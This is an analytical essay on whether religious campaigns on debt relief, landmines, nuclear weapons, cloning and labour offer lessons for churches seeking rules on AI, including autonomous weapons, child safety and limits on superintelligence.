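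It is harder to tell what the institute has drafted. The institute hosted and promoted the letter to Trump, but that does not show that it wrote it. A May 2026 draft paper for the G20 Interfaith Forum (2026) has a passage almost identical to one on the institute's website, praising religions for their "unmatched experience" in organising communities. If the forum's writer took the passage from the institute, the borrowing was minor, because the passage makes no policy demand.

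Some evidence suggests that the institute affects which subjects religious leaders discuss. The All Africa Conference of Churches also took part in a Berlin symposium that church organisations ran themselves. The Conference's *Faith Leaders Call for Ethical Use and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* gives the symposium's theme as digital rights and AI accountability. AGI was much more prominent in Nairobi. However, churches may invite the institute when they already want to discuss AGI.

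Religious leaders can also turn campaigners down. The appeal from the Vatican workshop asked Leo to support a prohibition on superintelligence. His encyclical, published eight months later, did not propose one.

The institute argues that clergy need outside help because they are "largely under-informed" about AI, which changes faster than churches can follow. Earlier campaigns support this argument. Landmine campaigners relied on Red Cross surgeons for medical evidence, and the Vatican asked economists to write its 2025 plan on debt. A church without technical advice might demand something impossible or useless. But whoever explains the technology also decides which risks to emphasise, and the institute has its own campaign to promote.

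Churches can reduce this problem by consulting experts who disagree with each other and by publishing who paid for their work. They also have other sources of money, such as the University of Notre Dame, a Catholic institution that gave more than $800,000 to 12 organisations for work on faith and AI, according to Heinzekehr, in *Institute for Ethics and the Common Good awards faith and AI*. Companies are a riskier source. IBM has supported the Vatican's outreach to universities, Religion News Service reported, even though the Rome Call is supposed to improve the conduct of companies including IBM.

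### Do rules for everyone need reasons that everyone can accept?

Even if a religious leader spoke for every believer, rules on AI would also bind non-believers, who could reasonably ask for reasons that do not depend on a religion they reject.

The American philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known version of this objection in *Political Liberalism* (1993) and later essays. He held that citizens of a democracy owe each other "public reasons" for their most basic laws, meaning reasons that people of different religions, or none, could reasonably accept. In his final version, people may use religious arguments in politics at any time, provided they also offer sufficient public reasons in due course. The duty falls mainly on judges, legislators, candidates and voters, and it does not limit what a pastor preaches or a church publishes.

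Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher, thought this was still unfair to believers who cannot separate their politics from their faith. In *Religion in the Public Sphere* (2006) he proposed that citizens be free to argue in purely religious language, but that someone must translate their reasons into common language before a parliament, court or ministry acts on them. Secular citizens should help with the translation, because religious traditions may contain moral insights they would otherwise miss. One of his examples is the belief that God made people in his image, which became the secular idea that all people have equal dignity.

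Some philosophers reject both proposals. Nicholas Wolterstorff, a Christian philosopher, argued that citizens should be free to offer and act on their religious reasons without translating them. Others add that translation removes what made a religious reason persuasive. Habermas partly conceded this in a 2001 speech, saying that something was lost when sin became mere guilt.

These positions lead to different judgements on the claim that human dignity forbids leaving lethal decisions to machines. In their April 2026 letter to Congress, religious leaders criticised the Pentagon's policy and wrote that "as a matter of conscience" people must never delegate such a decision to a machine, Axios reported. Rawls could accept the criticism of the policy as a public reason, because people of any religion can see why a safeguard on lethal decisions should not depend on the defence secretary alone.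 But that criticism only supports putting a rule into law. The letter bases its call for an absolute ban on conscience, so legislators would need another public reason to adopt one.

Habermas's method could translate a religious argument into common language. A believer might say that life is sacred because God made it, so only someone who can grasp its value may decide to end it. The translated argument could be that people have a right not to die through a process in which nobody considered the worth of their lives and nobody can be held responsible for their deaths. Human Rights Watch makes a similar argument without any theology.

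Non-believers can also reject the translated argument. Suppose an autonomous weapon mistakenly killed half as many civilians as human soldiers did. Someone who values dignity because it protects people might conclude that the weapon should be used. A believer who thinks delegating the decision to kill is wrong in itself would still object, however accurate the weapon became. Translation can lose this unconditional objection, which a campaign for a permanent ban would badly need.

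Such firmness does not require religion, since followers of the philosopher Immanuel Kant also think that some ways of treating people are wrong regardless of the results. Southern Baptists share the religious premise but are much more accepting of military AI, so the premise alone does not settle the question.

Pope Leo uses both religious and common language. Hedges (2026) points out in *Religious Authority and the Global Conversation on Artificial Intelligence and Ethics* that the pope bases human worth on God's image in *Magnifica Humanitas* and also appeals to universal human rights, which lets him address both Catholics and a wider audience. The Rome Call is almost entirely in common language. Francesca Rossi of IBM told Religion News Service that nobody had written it from the viewpoint of one religion. This probably made it easier for companies to sign, but also harder to tell apart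 from secular principles.

Anyone making a religious argument at the arms talks in Geneva in practice has to translate it into terms that people of other faiths and of none can accept, whatever philosophers conclude about translation. The governments that have to agree there include China's, whose ruling party is officially atheist, and those of countries with Muslim, Hindu, Buddhist and Christian majorities. A diplomat who relied only on the belief that God made people in his image would have no argument for delegates who do not share it.

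## Does what worked on debt, landmines and climate carry over to AI?

Religious campaigners on AI lack most of the advantages that helped the debt and landmine campaigns, though they come fairly close when they demand protection for children. The biggest difference is that governments could cancel bad debts and scrap landmines without giving up much that they valued, whereas many governments and companies see advanced AI as vital to their future.

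### What helped the earlier campaigns?

Seven conditions seem to have mattered in the three earlier cases. The table scores each case on them and for now treats religious demands on AI as a single campaign.

| Condition | Debt relief | Landmines | Climate | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A simple demand | Yes: cancel unpayable debts by the end of 2000 | Yes: ban one type of weapon | Partly: cut emissions, but by how much, and who pays? | No: many separate demands |
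| A visible victim | Partly: poor people, but the harm was indirect | Yes: amputees | Partly: many victims, but causes are hard to trace | Partly: some bereaved families, but much of the harm is hidden or in the future |
| Few decision-makers | Yes: the G7 and two main lenders | Partly: many states, but none had a veto | No: nearly 200 governments | Partly: few leading developers, but they compete |
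| Low cost to those who must agree | Yes: much of the debt was unpayable | Yes in 1997, less so since 2022 | No: whole industries had to change | No, for most demands |
| Compliance that outsiders can check | Yes: lenders report what they cancel | Partly: stockpiles are easier to check than secret use | Partly: countries report emissions but choose their own targets | Partly: outsiders can test products but rarely see how companies develop them |
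| Religious workers on the ground | Yes: missionaries and aid workers | Yes: Jesuits in refugee camps | Partly: aid workers in affected areas | Partly: clergy near affected families and workers |
| Secular allies with technical skill | Yes: economists | Yes: surgeons and deminers | Yes: climate scientists | Yes: AI researchers |

Debt relief fully meets six of the conditions, landmines five, and climate and AI only one each. This matches the evidence of religious influence, which is strongest for debt relief, but the match proves little because the conditions were drawn from the same cases scored in the table.

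Three cases are also too few to show which of the seven conditions mattered most. For example, all three campaigns had skilled secular allies, so having allies cannot explain why churches achieved more on debt than on climate, though a campaign may still need them.

### Why does AI meet so few of the conditions?

Religious leaders want many things from AI companies and governments. According to The Nation Thailand (2026), the Pope asks in *Magnifica Humanitas* alone for limits on weapons, protection for jobs, independent oversight and an end to exploitation in AI supply chains. A finance minister in 1999 knew what campaigners meant by cancelling a debt, but a minister whom the Pope asks to "disarm" AI would first have to choose which of these demands to take up.

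AI already has some identifiable victims, such as the teenager whose mother attended the Vatican's conference on children and AI. Others are harder to see, including the hidden workers the encyclical mentions, who label data and moderate content, and job applicants who may never learn that an algorithm rejected them. Superintelligence does not exist yet, so nobody can testify to harm from it.

Only a few companies build the most capable AI, so a campaigner might hope to persuade them one by one. Leo XIV is less hopeful about this concentration, and writes in paragraph 5 that states used to guide innovation but its main drivers are now private companies with more resources than many governments. The companies also compete, so if one holds back, its rivals can carry on. Creditors had a similar problem in 2000, when some hesitated to pay until they knew the United States would, but a vote in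 Congress solved it.

Debt relief cost the United States very little, but most demands about AI would require governments or companies to give up something they want. The United States and Russia opposed binding rules on autonomous weapons as recently as November 2026, and the evangelicals who wrote to President Trump agreed with him that their country must win the AI race.

Outsiders can test a finished chatbot, as Israelsen and colleagues did, but they can rarely see how a company trains its models or what its unreleased models can do. Weapons pose a different problem, because a drone looks the same whether a soldier approves each strike or its software does.

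Churches do have people close to some of the harm from AI. Parish clergy meet families who worry about chatbots, and missionaries and aid agencies work in countries where people label data or mine the minerals in computer hardware. But no church appears to have built an AI campaign around the people affected, as the Jesuit Refugee Service built a landmine campaign around Cambodian amputees.

AI campaigners' main strength is their access to technical help. The Red Cross and Stop Killer Robots have years of experience with autonomous weapons, and many AI researchers support limits on superintelligence. However, religious groups rely heavily on the Future of Life Institute.

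### What happened when the Holy See backed a nuclear ban?

Debt relief and the landmine ban are well known partly because they succeeded, so they make religious institutions look more effective than they are. The nuclear weapons ban is a harder case. The Pope compared the need to govern AI with the Church's long-standing call for nuclear disarmament, according to The Nation Thailand.

In July 2017 a UN conference adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons by 122 votes to 1, with the Netherlands voting against and Singapore abstaining. The Holy See, which had a vote at the conference, supported the treaty and ratified it on 20 September, the first day states could do so.

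The treaty now has 75 parties, and another 26 states have signed but not ratified it, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026), a reprint of a UN News report. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined. They still have more than 12,000 warheads, and the president of the UN General Assembly expects the total to grow. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026.

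The nuclear weapons ban treaty's first review conference ended on 4 December 2026 with a declaration that condemned the "fallacy" of nuclear deterrence, according to *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026), a Jiji Press report. Governments also agreed to set up a way to help victims of nuclear testing but postponed creating a trust fund to pay for it, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). IPS (2026) reported that delegates at the 2026 conference on the older Non-Proliferation Treaty, which most nuclear powers belong to, seldom acknowledged the ban.

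The nuclear ban meets several of the seven conditions. Its demand is simple, only nine states have weapons to give up, and the Red Cross supports it. Survivors have campaigned for it, including Setsuko Thurlow, who was 13 when the United States bombed Hiroshima and who spoke at the review conference. The ban fails the condition that governments give up little by complying, since nuclear-armed governments believe these weapons protect them from attack.

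Checking compliance would also be difficult. The treaty text in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) requires members to designate an international authority to verify that a state has eliminated its nuclear programme, but does not name one.

The landmine ban achieved much more than the nuclear ban, even though the United States, Russia and China rejected both. Many countries that joined the landmine ban had mines to destroy, whereas no member of the nuclear ban has nuclear weapons. More than a third of the world's states have joined the nuclear ban, roughly the share at which Finnemore and Sikkink expect a tipping point, but the critical states have not.

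Supporters hope the ban will gradually make nuclear weapons shameful to own, and five years in force may be too short to judge whether it will. A treaty on superintelligence without the United States and China would have the same weakness as the ban, because its members would be giving up something they could not build.

### What happened with human cloning?

The Holy See also took a clear position on cloning, another new technology that many people feared. Governments began discussing a UN treaty in 2001. They all wanted to ban cloning to produce a baby, but disagreed about cloning embryos for medical research. The Holy See wanted to ban both, because it teaches that people must protect human life from conception onward. As an observer it had no vote in the General Assembly, but Costa Rica and the United States pushed for the same ban.

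Governments could not agree on a treaty, so they settled for a declaration that states should prohibit all human cloning "inasmuch as" it is incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life. That wording lets each state decide whether research cloning is compatible. The vote on 8 March 2005 was 84 in favour and 34 against, with 37 abstentions and 36 members absent (United Nations, 2005).

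The UN declaration against human cloning is not binding. Britain and South Korea said it would not affect their policies on research cloning, and India and China also kept theirs. Opponents argued that the split committee vote had already deprived the text of political weight, according to Times Higher Education's *UN resolution against human cloning lacks political weight, say opponents* (2005). Progress Educational Trust's *UN adopts non-binding human cloning ban* reported that the Bush administration nevertheless claimed the declaration as a victory.

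Countries with many Catholics were divided. Italy, Ireland, Poland, Mexico and the Philippines voted for the declaration, but Brazil, France, Spain and Belgium voted against it. Muslim countries all abstained in committee, but Saudi Arabia, Bangladesh and several others later supported the final text.

Britain's representative said that the "intransigence" of those who wanted a total ban on human cloning had prevented a treaty against reproductive cloning. But some supporters of a total ban believed that research cloning sacrificed one human life to help another, so a treaty that did not cover it would have tolerated a serious wrong.

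Religious groups could face the same choice over autonomous weapons. Many governments agree that a machine should not decide to kill on its own. Fewer would accept the demand to halt the use of AI throughout military targeting, which the World Council of Churches signed in 2026, or the Holy See's proposal to ban weapons that can be expected to cause accidental casualties. Neither body has said it would reject a narrower treaty. If their allies in government rejected one, they could lose the rule against machines deciding to kill, which almost everyone supports.

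The cloning case is also somewhat encouraging. Many countries have banned reproductive cloning in their own laws, and no scientist has credibly reported the birth of a cloned human. A norm can therefore hold for two decades without a UN treaty, at least when few people want to break it.

### Is *Rerum Novarum* a good precedent?

Leo XIV presents *Magnifica Humanitas* as a successor to *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's 1891 encyclical on industrial workers. According to Transformer, the earlier text helped to inspire child labour laws, shorter working hours and Europe's Christian Democratic parties over the following decades, though historians give it less credit. If Transformer is right, a papal letter could eventually help to reshape an economy.

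Some of these reforms had already begun. Britain restricted child labour in textile mills in 1833, and British trade unions existed long before the encyclical. *Rerum Novarum* recommended "associations" of workers, but according to *The Myth of Rerum Novarum* (2012), its drafters thought the associations' main purpose was religious. The encyclical also favoured associations that combined workers with employers. Governments were influencing the Vatican as well. In 1890 the German emperor called a conference on labour protection and invited the Pope, which helped to prompt the encyclical.

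The case for *Rerum Novarum*'s influence is stronger in the United States. Drake (2025) argues in *What Rerum Novarum Did and Did Not Do* that the encyclical helped trade unions win public recognition. But business leaders used its condemnation of socialism to discredit workers' wider demands. Catholic social teaching shaped the outlook of union leaders from Philip Murray in the 1930s to Cesar Chavez in the 1960s, according to Georgetown University's *KI Director Reflects on 125th Anniversary of Rerum Novarum*.

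The dates rule out *Rerum Novarum* as the origin of most Christian Democratic parties. Kalyvas (1998), in *From Pulpit to Party*, studied the five countries where their predecessors formed:

| Country | Year the party formed |
|---|---|
| Germany | 1871 |
| Netherlands | 1879 (Calvinist), 1888 (Catholic) |
| Belgium | 1884 |
| Austria | 1890 |
| Italy | 1919 |

Only the Italian party came after the encyclical. Kalyvas argues that the Catholic Church had tried to prevent such parties. When liberal governments reduced its control of schools and family life, it organised lay Catholics into large associations and later had them support conservative politicians. These alliances did unexpectedly well in elections, which gave Catholic activists enough power to form their own parties. Church leaders who mobilise believers over AI might also be unable to control what those believers go on to demand.

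Catholic teaching itself took decades to develop. Leo XIV writes in paragraph 30 that *Rerum Novarum* affirmed the right to a wage that supports a worker's family. According to *The Myth of Rerum Novarum*, however, the first drafter, a Jesuit, wanted a family wage, but a cardinal replaced it with a lower one. The requirement was explicit by 1931, in Pius XI's *Quadragesimo Anno*, issued for the fortieth anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*. The 1931 encyclical also set out the principle of subsidiarity, which Leo now applies to technology companies.

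American workers waited even longer for national laws. Congress protected the right of most private-sector workers to organise in 1935, 44 years after *Rerum Novarum*, and limited child labour and working hours three years later. On that timetable, *Magnifica Humanitas* would influence national law in the early 2070s. This assumes that the 1891 text deserves some credit for those laws, which also owed a great deal to unions and the Depression.

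AI changes much faster than that. The Rome Call was becoming dated within three years, and the UN's plans for rules on AI and autonomous weapons allow only one or two years. Jubilee 2000 and the landmine campaign are better guides to how quickly a campaign can succeed, since each won its main demand about five years after it began. They moved quickly because each asked for a single decision, whereas Leo XIII wanted to change the relationship between workers and employers.

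### Which AI demands most resemble the successes?

The prospects look different once AI is split into separate demands.

| Demand | Closest earlier case | Main advantage | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child safety | Debt relief | Identifiable victims and low cost | Agreeing on age limits and who pays |
| Autonomous weapons | Landmines | A specific ban that many states support | Armies want the weapons |
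| Labour protection | *Rerum Novarum* | Churches and unions have long experience of the issue | Very large numbers of employers would have to comply |
| Limits on superintelligence | Nuclear weapons ban | Few companies could build it | Those companies and their governments want it most |

Child safety meets the most conditions. A company can restrict how its chatbot talks to children without giving up its most capable models, and a researcher can check the restrictions by posing as a 12-year-old. But churches may add little, because parents, state attorneys general and the courts are pressing for the same protection. The debt campaign was similarly least needed in Britain.

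A ban on autonomous weapons has much in common with the landmine ban, including support from about 100 countries for binding rules. Those countries could leave the Geneva talks and write their own treaty, as Canada and its allies did with landmines. How much the treaty achieved would depend on whether its members would otherwise have bought or built the weapons. A treaty among states that never wanted them would be more like the nuclear ban, which no nuclear-armed state has joined.

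A weapon is sometimes easier to ban before armies depend on it. The 1995 Vienna conference failed to ban landmines but did ban blinding lasers, which had not become standard equipment. The chance to ban autonomous weapons this early may be passing, since some armies may already be using them.

The lessons of *Rerum Novarum*, good and bad, are most relevant to the demand for labour protection. The Nation Thailand reported that Christopher Olah of Anthropic said at the launch of *Magnifica Humanitas* that AI might displace human labour on a very large scale. A general duty to protect workers would involve employers in every industry, and a company that kept its staff could lose business to one that did not. A narrower demand would be easier to win. Churches could ask the leading developers to guarantee fair pay and counselling for the people who label their data and review violent material.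 This would affect a few large buyers of this work, cost them relatively little and give church workers specific people to speak for.

Limits on superintelligence are simple to describe, and only a few companies could break them soon. Training the largest models takes huge data centres, which are hard to hide, though an inspector would need access to know what was happening inside. Nobody has superintelligence yet, so governments would be giving up something they hope to have rather than a weapon they already rely on. Superintelligence resembles reproductive cloning in this respect, but few powerful people wanted cloned babies, whereas the companies trying to build superintelligence expect it to bring enormous wealth and power.

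### Is AI too different for these comparisons to help?

A sceptic could argue that none of these cases resembles AI closely enough to be useful. Landmines changed little while campaigners were trying to ban them, so a demand from 1992 still made sense in 1997, but a demand about today's AI might be out of date before governments agreed on it. Landmines also had few uses worth defending, while AI may help doctors and teachers as well as armies, so a ban is seldom the obvious answer.

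The most serious difference is that a campaign to keep superintelligence under human control cannot depend on survivors' testimony. Campaigners against landmines could point to thousands of injured people, and governments had time to learn from what had gone wrong. If superintelligence escaped human control, there might be no later chance to make rules.

Leo XIV partly agrees with the sceptic. In paragraph 4 he writes that repeating what Leo XIII taught is not enough, and that the effects of new technologies are hard to assess because nobody can fully predict where they will lead.

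These differences matter less for some demands than for others. A child harmed by a chatbot is as visible a victim as any in the earlier campaigns, and rules on autonomous weapons have to get past many of the same military powers that rejected the landmine ban. The comparison is mainly about how governments respond when asked to give something up, and there is little reason to think AI has changed that. The comparison is least reliable for superintelligence, which is still hypothetical and has the highest stakes.

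The sceptic's argument also works against religious campaigners. If AI is too new for the failure of the nuclear ban to be relevant, then the success of Jubilee 2000 isn't relevant either, and neither is *Rerum Novarum*.
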